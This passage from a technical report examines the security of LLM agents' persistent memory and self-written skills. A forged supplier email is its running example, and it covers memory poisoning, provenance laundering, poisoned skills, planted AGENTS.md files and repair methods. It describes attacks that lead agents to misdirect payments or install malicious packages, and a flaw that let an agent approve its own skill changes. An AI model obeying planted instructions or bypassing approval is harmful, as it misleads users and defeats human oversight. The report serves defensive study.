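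Saving more also makes attacks more likely to succeed. In *Understanding Stage-Wise Utility-Risk Trade-offs in LLM Agent Memory*, Zang, Cao and colleagues (2026) gave agents built on 11 models one helpful text and one planted text, and varied how much of each the agents saved. When agents saved less than 30%, attacks almost never worked, but even without an attack they answered at most 15% to 20% of questions correctly. When they saved half, they answered 20% to 42% correctly, and attacks generally succeeded less than 10% of the time. Saving everything raised accuracy further, but attacks then succeeded 37% to 64% of the time.

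Attacks began to work at a lower share when the texts were longer, so no single share is safe in every case. The method of choosing what to save also mattered. In a test with one model, when a language model picked the most useful half, 43% to 47% of answers were correct and 2% to 8% of attacks succeeded. When the material was taken in chronological order, 33% of answers were correct and 27% of attacks succeeded.

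Relevance scores offer less protection when the agent recalls entries. Across four memory products, recalling seven entries instead of one raised accuracy from 25–29% to 53–64%, but it also raised attack success from 5–12% to 36–54%. A forged note about the furniture supplier's account is just as relevant to the supplier's invoice as the genuine note, so deleting low-scoring entries would remove old catering orders and leave the forgery.

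### Summaries that sound too certain

Summarising can save a lot of space, but it may drop the doubts in the original. Kwon (2026), in *Manufactured Confidence*, gave two memory products, Mem0 and LangMem, five wordings of a casual remark that a colleague had become an administrator. Both products stored every wording as a settled, dated fact. A store that kept each message word for word never did this.

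Kwon tested the effect of wording by putting different versions of the false claim directly into the context of an agent that controls access. The colleague really had only viewing rights. When the claim was a flat statement, agents on all five models wrongly granted 81% of requests, and citing a forged official record made no difference. Adding "probably" reduced this to zero on two Claude models and to between 24% and 40% on the other three. Adding "reportedly" hardly helped, since four of the five models granted as many requests as they did for the flat statement.

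This can happen without an attacker. In some of Kwon's test conversations, the colleague really was an administrator at first but lost the role in a session the agent never saw. The agent then wrongly granted 69% of requests with Mem0 and 75% with LangMem. When the correction came up in the same conversation, both products updated the note and the agent wrongly granted no requests. Kwon invented the scenarios and used only 16 requests per product for this test, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often this happens in practice.

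When the summarising model was told to keep the speaker's uncertainty, wrong grants based on hearsay fell from 45% to 10%, and the agent still acted on statements that were confident to begin with. However, an attacker can get around this by stating a lie confidently. Letting the agent also check a staff directory helped more. It then made no wrong grants on any of the three models tested, though the directory was always right.

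### Outside claims that become the user's history

A summary can also obscure who made a claim. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (Xu, Xiao et al., 2026) studied cases in which a model condensed text from a web page or email into a note that read like the user's own habit or established procedure. The rewriting often removed suspicious wording that a filter could detect but kept the detail the attacker needed.

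On tasks adapted from AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that use tools, a small Qwen model rewrote 99% of the outside texts this way. Only 8.3% of the attacks led to a harmful action during the test, but the notes stay in memory, and a later request may lead the agent to act on them.

Filtering the finished summaries for signs of an outside source had no effect, because the model had already removed those signs. Asking the model to mention sources in the text of its notes didn't work either. On invented test cases, 97% to 100% of attacks still succeeded. Xu and colleagues instead have the runtime store the source separately, where the summarising model can't edit it. The runtime then checks the source before a risky action. No attack succeeded, and every action the user had confirmed went ahead. The defence depends on accurate records. When the researchers forged 10% of the confirmations,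 8.8% of attacks succeeded.

The models in that study were mostly small and old, but newer ones have the same weakness. In *When Memory Becomes Authority*, Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026) wrote 350 pairs of conversations. Both conversations in a pair contained the same claim, but in one it came from the user and in the other from a source that couldn't authorise the later action, such as a tool result. They tested seven ways of writing memories with each of seven models. Of the 49 combinations, 48 saved some unauthorised claims as notes that read as authorised, and the other didn't save any of these claims at all.

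On average, the systems dropped 74.0% of the unauthorised claims, saved 8.2% with their limits intact and saved 17.8% with more authority than they should have had. About two-thirds of the claims they saved lost their limits. The models that seemed safest mostly saved fewer claims. When the researchers made the models save the claim, the share with too much authority rose to 55.8%. Adding an instruction to record the speaker and whether the user had agreed reduced that share to 9.9%.

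Ordinary programming mistakes can also erase provenance. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (2026) describes a merging step that rebuilt each entry's metadata from a fixed list of fields. It silently dropped all other fields, including the number of earlier notes supporting the entry, which a later step needed to decide what to keep. The developers now automatically test whether this information survives a merge. If the model leaves out a note, they carry it over unchanged.

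### Merging a stated and an emailed account

Suppose the employee told the assistant in March that the furniture supplier's account ends in 4471, and an email in June gave an account ending in 9902. Both notes concern the same topic, so the runtime merges them before the July invoice arrives. The table assumes a gate that prompts the employee before a payment uses a value labelled untrusted.

| Merging rule | What memory then holds | If the email is a forgery | If the supplier really changed banks |
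|---|---|---|---|
| Newest value wins, no source | 9902, as an ordinary note | The money goes to the forger | The payment is correct |
| Newest value wins, most trusted label | 9902, labelled as the employee's statement | The gate lets the payment to the forger through | The payment is correct |
| Newest value wins, least trusted label | 9902, labelled untrusted | The gate asks, but memory no longer holds 4471 for comparison | The payment is correct once the employee confirms |
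| Employee's value wins | 4471, labelled as the employee's statement | The payment is correct | The payment goes to the old account, and memory holds no sign of the change |
| One entry, a label for each value | 4471 from the employee, 9902 from the email | The assistant pays 4471 and can mention the email | The assistant pays 4471 unless the employee confirms 9902 |
| No merging across trust levels | Two separate entries | The assistant pays 4471 and can mention the email | The assistant pays 4471 unless the employee confirms 9902 |

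Giving a note the label of its least trusted source can block legitimate work as well as unauthorised actions. Zhan and colleagues tested a strict version, in which every note took the label of the least trusted source in the whole batch of messages. Unauthorised actions fell from 50.3% to 5.1%, but completed legitimate tasks also fell, from 49.4% to 5.1%. Nearly all the remaining actions came from GPT-5.4 mini, which often did not follow the labels. With the other six models, the agent took almost no actions, authorised or not.

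Labelling each claim by its own source worked much better. When the researchers supplied the correct labels, 5.8% of unauthorised actions went ahead, and the agents completed 53.9% of legitimate tasks. In a test of the full process, a language model picked the message that supported each note, and a fixed rule turned that message's source into a label. Unauthorised actions fell from 59 of 350 cases to none, while completed legitimate tasks went from 139 to 140. Many of the other legitimate tasks failed because the agent had never saved the necessary fact. An attacker might still try to mislead the model that matches notes with messages.

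Motwani measured how merging affects a user's own statements in a setup with labels but no gate, where each merged entry took the lowest trust level and the earliest expiry date of its parts. Even without an attack, 55 of Claude Sonnet 5.5's 130 exchanges with the user concerned a detail the user had already given, as did 80 of Gemini 3.8 Flash's 155. Under attack, the detail Sonnet needed was missing in 12% of requests, compared with 2% when the runtime kept entries with different trust levels separate. The gap was between 4 and 10 percentage points for every model, and Motwani attributes it to these merges. Keeping the entries separate preserved the users' statements, but it also means storing more entries and leaving some conflicts for the user to settle.

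Merging by topic could also help an attacker who has split an attack across several notes. Gao and colleagues explain that such an attack works only when the agent recalls the pieces together. If the runtime merged them into one entry, a search would return them all at once. However, the runtime could also catch the attack during the merge if it checks the new entry as well as the original notes.

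### When merging removes a planted entry

Merging and updating memories can make attacks less successful. Zang and colleagues tested four memory products with these functions on and off. Attack success was 11 to 25 percentage points lower with them on. Accuracy without an attack changed little, ranging from a gain of 0.8 points to a loss of 3.9 points.

This seems to contradict the results on lost sources, but the tests differed. In Zang and colleagues' tests, the agent had also received the correct information, so the merging step usually had something to compare the planted entry with. In Xu and Zhan's tests, there was often no competing claim. Merging may therefore help protect an account number the company already uses, but there is nothing to compare a new supplier's first account number with.

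The researchers also compared fixed rules for handling suspicious entries. Excluding entries from untrusted sources nearly eliminated an attack that arrived through a tool, but it did little against MINJA, in which the attacker is an ordinary user. With 500 entries in memory, this rule reduced MINJA's success rate from 52% to 37% without lowering accuracy. A rule that excluded new entries whose numbers conflicted with trusted ones reduced MINJA's success rate further, but lowered accuracy by 8 percentage points. In a purchasing department, the same rule would reject genuine price changes.

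### Expiry

Expiry limits how long a planted entry can stay in memory before it is used, but it doesn't distinguish planted entries from genuine ones. Motwani's runtime deleted untrusted entries after 20 sessions, while the requests that depended on planted items came as many as 40 sessions later. Legitimate facts disappeared too. Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick had every detail they needed when no defence was used, but with labels, expiry and a gate, they were missing a detail in 1% to 4% of requests, even with no attacker present.

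Facts the user had confirmed did not expire, so the gate kept some useful details in memory. Llama, which triggered the most confirmation prompts, lacked a detail in 4% of requests with the gate and 7% without it. Motwani also tried expiring only raw tool output. This made no difference for any model, because the agent's own notes about that output stayed in memory.

An expiry date stated in the source is often more useful than a timer. *MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a supplier document with a temporary payment procedure valid until 30 June. If the agent saves the procedure but not the date, it may still send a payment to the obsolete account on 13 July. Storing the date would prevent this, but an attacker can write any date into a document. The runtime could let a date from an untrusted source shorten an entry's life but never extend it.

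### Deleting by source or restoring a snapshot

If the company learns in August that the June email was a forgery, it can delete every note whose record lists that email. At the end of each run, Motwani retracted all the documents that had contained planted items. Without provenance, 67% to 93% of the planted items the agent had saved were still in memory, depending on the model, because the agent's notes didn't include a source. Newer values had already overwritten the rest. With provenance, none remained on any model.

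These figures cover only the planted items. Motwani's labels applied to a whole session, so retracting a bad document would also have deleted any good notes from other outside documents in that session. More precise provenance would reduce this loss.

*memorywire* (2026), which proposes a common format for memory operations, reports a test that counts both kinds of error. The researchers planted 30 entries in a memory and scored each recovery method as

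HM(*E*, *U*) × *R*,

where *E* is the share of planted material removed, *U* is the share of useful material kept, *R* measures how well the method stops the planted material from coming back, and HM is the harmonic mean. Doing nothing scores zero because *E* is zero, and wiping the memory scores zero because *U* is zero. The most effective recovery method relied on the recorded provenance of each entry. Detectors that look for suspicious content scored only 0.036, because the planted entries looked like plausible facts. The project's developers also built the benchmark, so an independent test would be useful.

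If nobody recorded the sources, the company can restore a snapshot, a copy of the whole memory from an earlier date. Going back to the day before the forged email removes the false number and everything the agent derived from it. It also removes every genuine note since June, and brings back notes the employee has since deleted and anything the attacker planted before that day. The company could reapply the employee's later statements from a log, but the log would have to be a reliable record of what the employee really said.

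### Finding everything a bad entry left behind

A complete repair has to cover every trace of a memory, including those outside the original entry. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) lists conversation logs, summaries, search indexes, learned lessons, shared stores and audit records as places where traces can survive. In the purchasing assistant, the forged number might be in the merged supplier note, a monthly summary and a record of the July payment, and copies might remain in the search index or a cache. If the runtime summarised the old conversation log again, it could recreate the note. Investigators may need to keep some of these records, but the runtime should exclude them from searches.

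*MEMOREPAIR* (2026) proposes withdrawing everything derived from the bad entry before repairing any of it, so the agent can't use a contaminated summary in the meantime. The runtime then rebuilds entries from the remaining good evidence and returns them to service only after checking them. Since rebuilding takes time and money, it chooses the entries that maximise

Σ *w*ᵢ*x*ᵢ − λ Σ *c*ᵢ*x*ᵢ,

where *x*ᵢ is 1 if entry *i* returns and 0 if it doesn't, *w*ᵢ is its value, *c*ᵢ is the cost of rebuilding it, and λ sets how much cost matters. An entry can return only if the withdrawn entries it depends on return too. The monthly summary, for example, would have to wait for a corrected supplier note.

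Many derived entries do not need rebuilding. *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?* (2026) compared two ways of choosing which ones to rebuild. Following every recorded link meant rebuilding 10.8 entries per test episode. Having a language model identify which sources each entry relied on reduced that to 6.0 and still repaired 97% to 100% of what was out of date. But the test concerned facts that had changed. After an attack, missing one entry could leave the forged number in use, so it is safer to withdraw all the derived entries first and be selective only about which to rebuild.

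*From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tests repair methods on 150 tasks in which a faulty memory had already led to a wrong answer. The researchers identified the faulty memories for each method in the table. They then checked whether the method produced the right answer and whether the failure returned when the agent handled the same request again with the repaired memory.

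| Repair method | Right answer after repair | Failure returned, among repaired cases | Good memories kept | Model calls per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear the whole memory | 40.7% | 19.7% | 0% | 4.0 |
| Delete all memories recalled for the task | 34.0% | 43.1% | 78.9% | 4.1 |
| Let a language model decide what to repair | 77.3% | 12.1% | 100% | 9.8 |
| Follow recorded dependencies, rerun only the affected steps | 85.3% | 26.6% | 100% | 5.7 |
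| Follow recorded dependencies, rerun nearly every step | 84.0% | 7.1% | 100% | 24.0 |

Following dependencies gave correct answers most often, but when only a few steps were rerun, many failures returned later, especially those caused by stale facts. Rerunning nearly every step prevented most of these repeat failures but took about four times as many model calls. The smaller repair may be good enough for a wrong delivery date, but the extra calls are probably worth making when the error is in a supplier's bank account. All the tests in the table used GPT-4o, and the researchers ran each method only once.

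The method's rule for keeping derived memories is also too lenient for some merges. A derived note can stay if at least one trusted source supports it, even if that source covers only part of the note. In the purchasing example, the rule could keep the merged supplier note because the employee's statement supports part of it, even though the account number came from the forged email. In the tests, 141 of 143 derived memories had enough support to stay, so the tests provide little evidence of how well the method removes contaminated summaries.

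Ordinary users don't usually have a list of faulty entries. Chen and colleagues tested a more realistic situation, in which the agent received a general request to clean up its memory and had to find the planted content itself. They ran 310 cases on 24 combinations of agent, memory system and model. On average, the agents removed the planted content in 86.3% of successfully poisoned cases but kept all the required good memories in only 62.5%. They did both in 56.1%, so in about 30% of cases they removed the planted content but also lost something useful.

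That standard is strict, since losing a single required memory counts as a failure. Results also varied widely with the agent and model used. With the memory system A-MEM, OpenClaw running GPT-5.5 fully repaired 93.3% of cases, while Hermes running DeepSeek-V4-Pro fully repaired 21.2%. A company needs to test its own combination of memory system, agent and model, including whether good notes survive the repair, because the choice of memory system alone doesn't show how well repair will work.

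Repairing the memory doesn't reverse what the agent has already done. The company still has to check every payment made to the supplier since June, contact the bank about any that went to the forged account, and cancel payments still waiting for approval.

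## Skill libraries that agents write and prune themselves

Cleaning the purchasing assistant's memory may leave a copy of the forger's work in its skill library. If the assistant paid the furniture supplier's July invoice without trouble, it may have saved its method as a skill to use with every supplier. Nobody published or installed that skill, so the checks on registries and publishers don't cover it.

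### From a finished task to a skill

Hermes writes skills of this kind. According to Nous Research, the agent may offer to save its approach after it solves a complex problem. Dash and colleagues list the events that can prompt this: an unfamiliar workflow, recovery from an error, a correction by the user, or a successful result. Nous Research's *Skills System* explains that users can also request a skill and point the agent to a folder or web address as its source.

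In an example from CodeCut's *Hermes Agent Can Write Its Own Skills*, Hermes debugged a script that trains a simple statistical model. It then saved the steps as a skill for cleaning machine-learning data, a much broader subject than the one script it had repaired.

The loop has four steps:

1. The agent does a task and reads emails, web pages and tool results along the way.
2. A model condenses the record of that run into a procedure, and the runtime saves it as a skill file.
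3. A later task matches the skill's description, and the runtime loads the skill.
4. The agent follows the procedure, then revises it in light of how the task went.

Outside text enters at the first step, because the record includes whatever the agent read. A web page the user offers as a source enters at the second step. Each later use brings in new documents, which can influence the next revision. Some systems also pool sessions from many users, so a stranger's entire session can become material for a skill. Dash and colleagues found that Hermes saved new skills without inspecting their content.

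### What a successful run shows

Hermes's revision loop treats every step that ran without an error as validated, and builds later versions around it. But software reports an error only when it can't do what the agent asked. If the assistant takes an account number from the latest email and the payment system accepts it, the loop treats that step as validated even if the account belongs to a forger, and later steps may come to depend on it.

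Dash and colleagues expect repeated revision to entrench a harmful step in this way. MPBench checked only one later session per case, so this remains a prediction. Hermes was the only agent in that test that could write skills. In 58% of attempts, the harmful step got into one of its skills, and 62% of those skills influenced the later session. Plausible false facts got into Hermes's memory slightly more often but influenced the later session less often.

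A bad procedure can also do more damage than a bad fact, because it directs what the agent does. A false account number misdirects payments to one supplier, and the company can catch it by checking the finance department's register. A skill that takes account numbers from the latest email puts payments to every supplier at risk, even after the company corrects the first number. The skill may contain no false statement for a fact-checker to find. A gate on the payment tool works in both cases, because it checks the account number no matter where the agent got it.

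### Poisoned experience

In *When Experience Becomes Instruction* (August 2026), Chen, Jiang and colleagues tested what happens when an attacker contributes some of the records a system learns from. They used SkillClaw, which pools sessions from many users, and Trace2Skill, which extracts lessons from records of completed runs. Each trial combined three planted records with 27 clean ones. The attacker's instruction appeared in the resulting skill in 546 of 600 trials (91.0%) on SkillClaw and 369 of 600 (61.5%) on Trace2Skill. On SkillClaw, the rate ranged from 70% to 100% depending on the model that wrote the skill.

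The number of planted records mattered more than their share of the batch. In batches of 30, the attack succeeded in 5 of 25 trials with one planted record, 21 with two and all 25 with three. With three planted records, it still succeeded in 22 of 25 trials when the batch grew to 100. These systems are designed to ignore one-off events and keep patterns that recur, so they can treat a few consistent planted records as genuine experience.

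The study examined only the text of the skills. The planted instructions had harmless targets and the researchers never ran them, so the 91% figure doesn't measure how often agents would cause harm. The researchers also left SkillClaw's optional quality checks off, but those checks assess whether a skill is useful, and a poisoned skill can still be useful. In one test, an agent with a poisoned spreadsheet skill fully solved 20% of ordinary tasks, compared with 18% without any skill.

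*EvoSkill Injection* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) assumes a more powerful attacker, who can write to the agent as its user. Its attacks succeeded 43.5% of the time at creating harmful skills and 54.6% of the time at making a stored skill more harmful through revision. These results apply more to a hijacked account than to a forged email.

An agent can learn a harmful skill from runs that were all correct. *SkillPoison* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) used only runs that had solved their tasks and passed verification. The resulting skills applied a habit that was right for those tasks to tasks where it was wrong. On a test of recognising paraphrases, an agent using Trace2Skill was 78.6% accurate after learning from 15 ordinary successful runs, but 3.8% accurate after learning from 15 that the attacker had chosen. With another system, AutoSkill, accuracy on the same test fell from 80.0%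 to 57.6%. The attacker must be able to choose and annotate the runs, which few outsiders could do, but the result means a company can't accept a skill just because every run behind it was correct.

Zhang and colleagues also tried the August attack 18 times in a small preliminary study, and it never produced the complete target behaviour. Nine of those attempts used Trace2Skill, on which Chen and colleagues had succeeded 61.5% of the time. In Zhang's main experiments, which used different tasks, the same attack sometimes worked very well. The success rates evidently depend heavily on the task and set-up, so none of them is a reliable estimate of how often the attack would work on a particular company's agent.

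### Skills that change memory and standing instructions

An installed skill can also change the agent's other stored text. The most influential target is an instruction file, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which gives the agent rules for all its work in a folder. According to KIberblick's *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten* (2026), Codex, Cursor and other coding agents share the AGENTS.md format. Claude Code reads CLAUDE.md or, since September, AGENTS.md if there is no CLAUDE.md. A skill affects only the tasks that the runtime loads it for, but a line it adds to one of these files can affect every session in that folder, even after someone removes the skill.

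A check of what changed during installation may find nothing, because a skill can cause changes later, when the agent follows its instructions using the agent's own tools. According to ClawHub's automated review of one skill, the package has no code and writes nothing to disk itself. But the skill's instructions encourage the agent to read and edit its memory file freely, and they contradict each other about whether the agent needs permission to act.

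An October 2026 incident shows how readily agents obey instruction files. Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable* reports that the company stopped a coding agent on a customer's computer from installing a known malicious package. The agent had started its session in the Downloads folder, where an AGENTS.md file instructed it to install the package and rewrite its own configuration. Nobody knows how the file got there, but the company showed that a web page can save such a file without a click, and reproduced the attack on Codex and Claude Code. Forever Security, which sells monitoring for agents, estimates that about half of its own customers run an agent in that folder.

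### What to check after uninstalling

Deleting a skill's folder removes its own text but none of the changes the agent made while following it. The company also has to look elsewhere:

| Where to look | What may remain | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent memory | Notes from sessions that loaded the skill | The notes' provenance records |
| AGENTS.md, CLAUDE.md and similar files, in every folder the agent could edit | Added or altered rules | The last version a person approved |
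| The agent's configuration | New permissions, tools or plugin sources | A saved copy of the settings |
| Skills the agent wrote or revised in the meantime | Steps copied from the removed skill | Versions from before the installation |
| Scheduled jobs | Tasks that still use the skill or one derived from it | The list of approved jobs |

Scheduled jobs are easy to overlook because they may not mention the original skill. According to Nous Research, when Hermes merges skills, it also updates the jobs that refer to them. A job may therefore load a harmful step under another name.

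The runtime usually can't trace a change to one skill, so investigators have to examine everything the agent wrote in any session that loaded the suspect skill. They should disable suspicious skills before repairing the memory, or the agent may write the same notes again. Keeping standing instruction files under version control makes this easier, as long as the agent can't approve its own changes.

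### Whether more instructions help

Large collections of instructions would be easier to justify if they made agents much better at their work. Two studies tested this for standing instruction files. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four combinations of coding agent and model on 438 tasks, and *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) compared Claude Code and Codex in 288 runs. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested skills on 87 tasks from eight fields, using 18 combinations of agent and model.

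| Study | Instructions added | Effect on task success |
|---|---|---|
| Gloaguen and colleagues | AGENTS.md written by a model | 0.5% and 2% lower on two benchmarks, not significant |
| Gloaguen and colleagues | AGENTS.md written by developers | 2.4% higher, not significant |
| Khatri, Claude Code | Full AGENTS.md | From 53.3% to 55.6%, not significant |
| Khatri, Codex | Full AGENTS.md | From 58.8% to 56.9%, not significant |
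| Li and colleagues | Curated skills | From 33.9% to 50.5% |
| Li and colleagues | Skills the agent wrote for itself | 8.1 to 11.5 points lower than with no skills |

The agents in Gloaguen and colleagues' tests did follow the files, exploring and testing more, but the extra work rarely changed the outcome. The model-written files raised costs by 20% to 23%, and agents did significantly better with developers' files. Khatri examined near misses and found that the agents had failed because of poor design or coding, not because they lacked a fact about the project. The study was too small to rule out modest effects, with only a 57% chance of detecting even a 30-point difference.

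One project's file did give a useful warning that the full set of tests took more than 20 minutes. With the file in its context, Claude Code ran the full set about 2.4 times per task instead of 3.7. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend including only requirements the agent wouldn't find in the project's ordinary documentation.

Curated skills did much better, perhaps because they supplied specialist procedures that the models lacked. The gain was 28.8 points in natural science but 11.6 in software engineering. More text didn't mean better results, though. Tasks with two or three skills gained 19.0 points, while those with four or more gained 10.1. Standard-length skills added 21.5 points and comprehensive ones only 0.7.

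Skills made results worse on 13 of the 87 tasks. Li and colleagues found that the harmful ones typically prescribed a single heavy procedure without specifying when it didn't apply. The skills in SkillPoison were harmful for a similar reason, so stating a skill's limits could improve performance and security. The invoice skill, for example, could explicitly exclude new suppliers and changed bank details.

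The poor results for self-written skills need careful interpretation. Some of the skills contained confident errors, the agent never found others, and writing them took effort away from the task. In an earlier run of the benchmark, described in *SoK* (2026), the loss was only 1.3 points. In the newer test, the agent wrote its skills before attempting the task, so unlike Hermes, it had no finished run to learn from.

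*Skill∞* (2026) describes a system that tests and revises its skills, and that also improved its own revision procedure. It scored 55.9% on SkillsBench with the original procedure and 60.7% with the improved one, which is higher than with human-curated skills. Under the improved procedure, a fix counts only if a new test run makes progress on the failure it was meant to correct, not if the revised text merely mentions the problem. Agents can therefore write good skills when test results determine what is kept. But a skill could pass tests on ordinary tasks and still go wrong on unusual ones.

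### Pruning the library

A crowded library can give an agent conflicting or unnecessary guidance. It also gives an attacker more places to hide a harmful step and investigators more files to read after an incident, so pruning helps with security as well as quality.

According to Nous Research, Hermes marks a skill it has written as stale after 30 days without use and archives it after 90. Users can exempt a skill or preview the changes. A skill that has never been used gets a grace period, since its first suitable task may not have come up yet. Hermes can also have a model merge overlapping skills, but this is off by default.

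Removing unused skills clears away abandoned experiments but won't catch a harmful skill in regular use. An invoice skill with a bad payment step may run every day and never become stale. Someone should also review the most-used skills, starting with those that can move money or send data. If a skill proves malicious, the company should delete the archived copy too, or keep it where the agent can't restore it.

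Merging skills is riskier than archiving them. A harmful step that applied only to furniture invoices could end up in a general payment skill and affect many more tasks. The merged skill needs its own review, and its record should list every skill that went into it.

### Review, versions and write permission

OpenClaw has been able to write skills since June 2026, through its Skill Workshop feature. According to OpenClaw, when a user asks for a reusable workflow, the agent drafts a proposal and leaves the skills in use unchanged. A person can inspect the proposal and its supporting files, then apply, revise or reject it. If approval is set to "pending", the agent writes no skill file until someone applies the proposal.

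The protection depends on the settings. According to ClawDocs' *Skill Workshop*, the default is automatic, which means a background review edits skills directly without asking for approval. A scanner still blocks proposals with critical findings, but OpenClaw recommends automatic writing only in trusted workspaces, and a workspace that processes suppliers' emails can hardly be called trusted. Hermes also requires approval for writing skills only if the user has switched it on.

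Separate write permission keeps the agent from approving its own work. OpenClaw's control interface requires only read permission to inspect proposals, but administrator permission to change or apply them. GitLab's *GHSA-cqwv-9qjx-vxw2* (2026), a July security advisory, describes a flaw that let the agent apply a proposal through a tool call even when the user had required approval. The runtime must therefore enforce the approval requirement itself and ignore any approval that the model supplies.

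Tests before adoption need similar enforcement. OpenClaw ties each evaluation to the exact revision tested and requires a new evaluation if the skill's live files have changed since. However, only a completed evaluation that returns "block" prevents adoption, so a skill can still be adopted if its evaluation crashes. For skills that can make payments, a company should require the evaluation to finish and pass. The tests should include cases where the skill ought to stop, such as an invoice with a new account number, and should check the proposed payment as well as whether the run finished.

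Chen and colleagues tried a check that accepted the pattern behind a skill only if at least three users from separate groups supported it. The check blocked all 25 poisoned candidates and accepted the only legitimate one, but one example is too few to show how often it would reject good skills. An attacker with several convincing accounts might also pass. An assistant that serves one department can't draw on many unrelated users, but it can at least avoid counting three payments based on the same email thread as independent evidence.

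Every revision needs these checks again. Badhe, Chung and Tiwari (2026) point out in *Agent Skill Security* that an update inherits the trust users placed in earlier versions, even if it adds permissions or new instructions. A self-revising agent can produce such updates after ordinary work, without a publisher announcing a release.

Version history limits the damage when a bad revision gets through. OpenClaw lets the user undo everything one review changed, which restores the earlier versions and archives any skills the review created. It also saves the current copy before restoring an old one, so legitimate later edits can be recovered. But to choose the right version, the company must know when the harmful step first appeared. If it recorded which runs and documents led to each revision, it could trace the July payment method back to the forged email and find the last version that didn't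 draw on that email.

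## Local and global memory

The forged email reached one employee's assistant, so the false account number stayed only in that assistant's notes and skills. If the whole company had shared one memory, any colleague's payment to the furniture supplier could have gone to the forger. But the employee's later phone call to the supplier would also have corrected the number for everyone.

Local memory is memory that only one agent, user or project can read and write. Global memory serves several at once. According to the survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), frameworks for cooperating agents go to one of two extremes. Some share everything, which is simple but leaks private information. Others give each agent a closed store, which prevents agents from learning from one another.

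### Four choices behind the question

"Local or global" combines four choices that a company can make separately: where the runtime stores the notes, who may read them, who may write them, and whether notes become shared automatically. *AIM* (Johnson, Kumankumah and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft system that keeps every user's notes in one index but returns only the public notes and the user's own private ones. Everyone may read a public note, but only its creator may change or delete it. Sharing is automatic because a language model decides whether each new note is public or private.

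Ding and colleagues use "scope" to mean the users, tasks, tools, times or groups for which a stored item may be used. In *Who Remembers What?*, Wang, Unal and colleagues (2026) distinguish four scopes and match each to an existing memory system.

| Scope | Who can read the note | Example in the purchasing department | Similar existing system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair | One user, with one agent | An employee wants short replies from this assistant but long ones from another | MemGPT |
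| User | One user, with any agent | The employee's preferred date format | MIRIX |
| Agent | Any user of one agent | A mistake this assistant tends to make with PDF invoices | G-Memory |
| Global | Everyone | A fault in the company's invoice software | SkillClaw |

These scopes leave out groups. A supplier's negotiated prices should be visible to every buyer but not the whole company, yet Wang and colleagues' system could only keep them with one user or show them to everyone. MemClaw, a commercial memory service, has a scope for teams. Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, list its other scopes as a single agent, a whole customer organisation, and notes under a special policy.

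Scope matters even for a person working alone, since MemoryTrap could spread from one of a developer's projects to the others.

### What sharing adds

Wang and colleagues ran the same tasks with different memory scopes. Five synthetic users worked with seven agents, including versions of Claude Code, Codex, Hermes and OpenClaw. Each of the three rounds had 171 attempts, mostly at programming tasks. After each round, the system wrote lessons into memory. Users stated their preferences for a summary document, such as its filename and date format, only in the first round. The table gives the percentage-point gains over no memory in the second and third rounds.

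| Memory | Gain in tasks passed | Gain on tasks that only other users with other agents had tried | Preferences kept | Turns per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 11% | 14.8 |
| Pair only | 4.3 | 1.6 | 80% | 14.8 |
| User only | 8.8 | 3.3 | 37% | 13.8 |
| Agent only | 5.1 | 3.3 | 12% | 13.8 |
| Global only | 11.5 | 8.9 | 11% | 11.4 |
| All four scopes, with regular review | 16.3 | 13.9 | 89% | 13.9 |

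Agents with global memory repeated less work and needed 23% fewer turns than agents without memory. But they followed no more of the users' preferences, even though the global memory could have recorded preferences under each user's name. In another test, agents given the wrong user's personal notes passed about as many tasks as before but followed only 21% to 33% of the preferences. Task knowledge evidently transfers between users much better than preferences do.

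The schedule repeated many tasks, which favours any memory that stores solutions. In another test with random assignments, the four-scope memory gained 10.1 points on tasks that nobody had tried before, compared with 5.5 for global memory. Including the cost of writing the notes, the version of the four-scope memory in the table cost about 11 times as much as running without memory. A version that wrote notes differently cost about four times as much and still gained 14.0 points.

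*Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026) reports that sharing notes helped most when a user had no relevant experience stored locally, and that enlarging the pool of notes did not necessarily improve results.

Sharing can also help one person's agents work together. *Kernel-Managed Shared Memory for System-Wide Personalization* (Lum and Zhang, 2026) tested this with three agents. One learned a user's preferences, another learned the user's current task, and the third answered vague questions such as what to focus on next. With GPT-4o, answers scored 4.69 out of 5 for using the preferences when the agents shared memory, and 1.05 when a standard memory product kept each agent's memory private. The low score was almost inevitable because the answering agent couldn't access what the others had learned. The set-ups also differed in other ways, so the gap overstates the effect of sharing.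 Still, a user who has told one agent something will often expect the others to know it.

Whether a shared correction reaches everyone depends on how the store handles updates. When Margalit and colleagues tested MemClaw in its stricter writing mode, other agents could find a new fact after about one search. However, a filter that rejects near-duplicates sometimes discarded a correction because it looked too much like the note it was meant to replace, so the service's contradiction detector, which runs later, never received it. Two notes giving different account numbers for the same supplier could be similar enough to cause this.

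### One user's convention becomes everyone's rule

Shared notes can mislead people even when nobody has planted a malicious one. Suppose one buyer tells the assistant to leave delivery charges out of price comparisons because head office pays for delivery. If the assistant applies that rule for a colleague whose branch pays for its own, it may recommend the wrong supplier.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of contamination between users in *No Attacker Needed*. They wrote 34 conventions that were reasonable for the person who stated them, then gave the agent related tasks from other users. The tests used GPT-4o with two kinds of shared memory: a bank of past questions and solutions for an agent that queries hospital databases, and a shared conversation history in a simulated Slack workspace. The agent had succeeded at every later task when the first user's convention was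 not in memory.

The conventions changed the outcome in 59.6% and 70.7% of runs on the two hospital databases and in 57.4% on Slack. Yang and colleagues sorted them into three types:

- **Meaning:** one user defined "last year" as the past 12 months, and the agent used that definition for someone who meant the calendar year.
- **Processing:** one user wanted costs rounded to whole numbers, and the agent rounded them for a user who needed exact figures.
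- **Procedure:** one user wanted each patient counted once, and the agent did the same for a user who wanted every occurrence counted.

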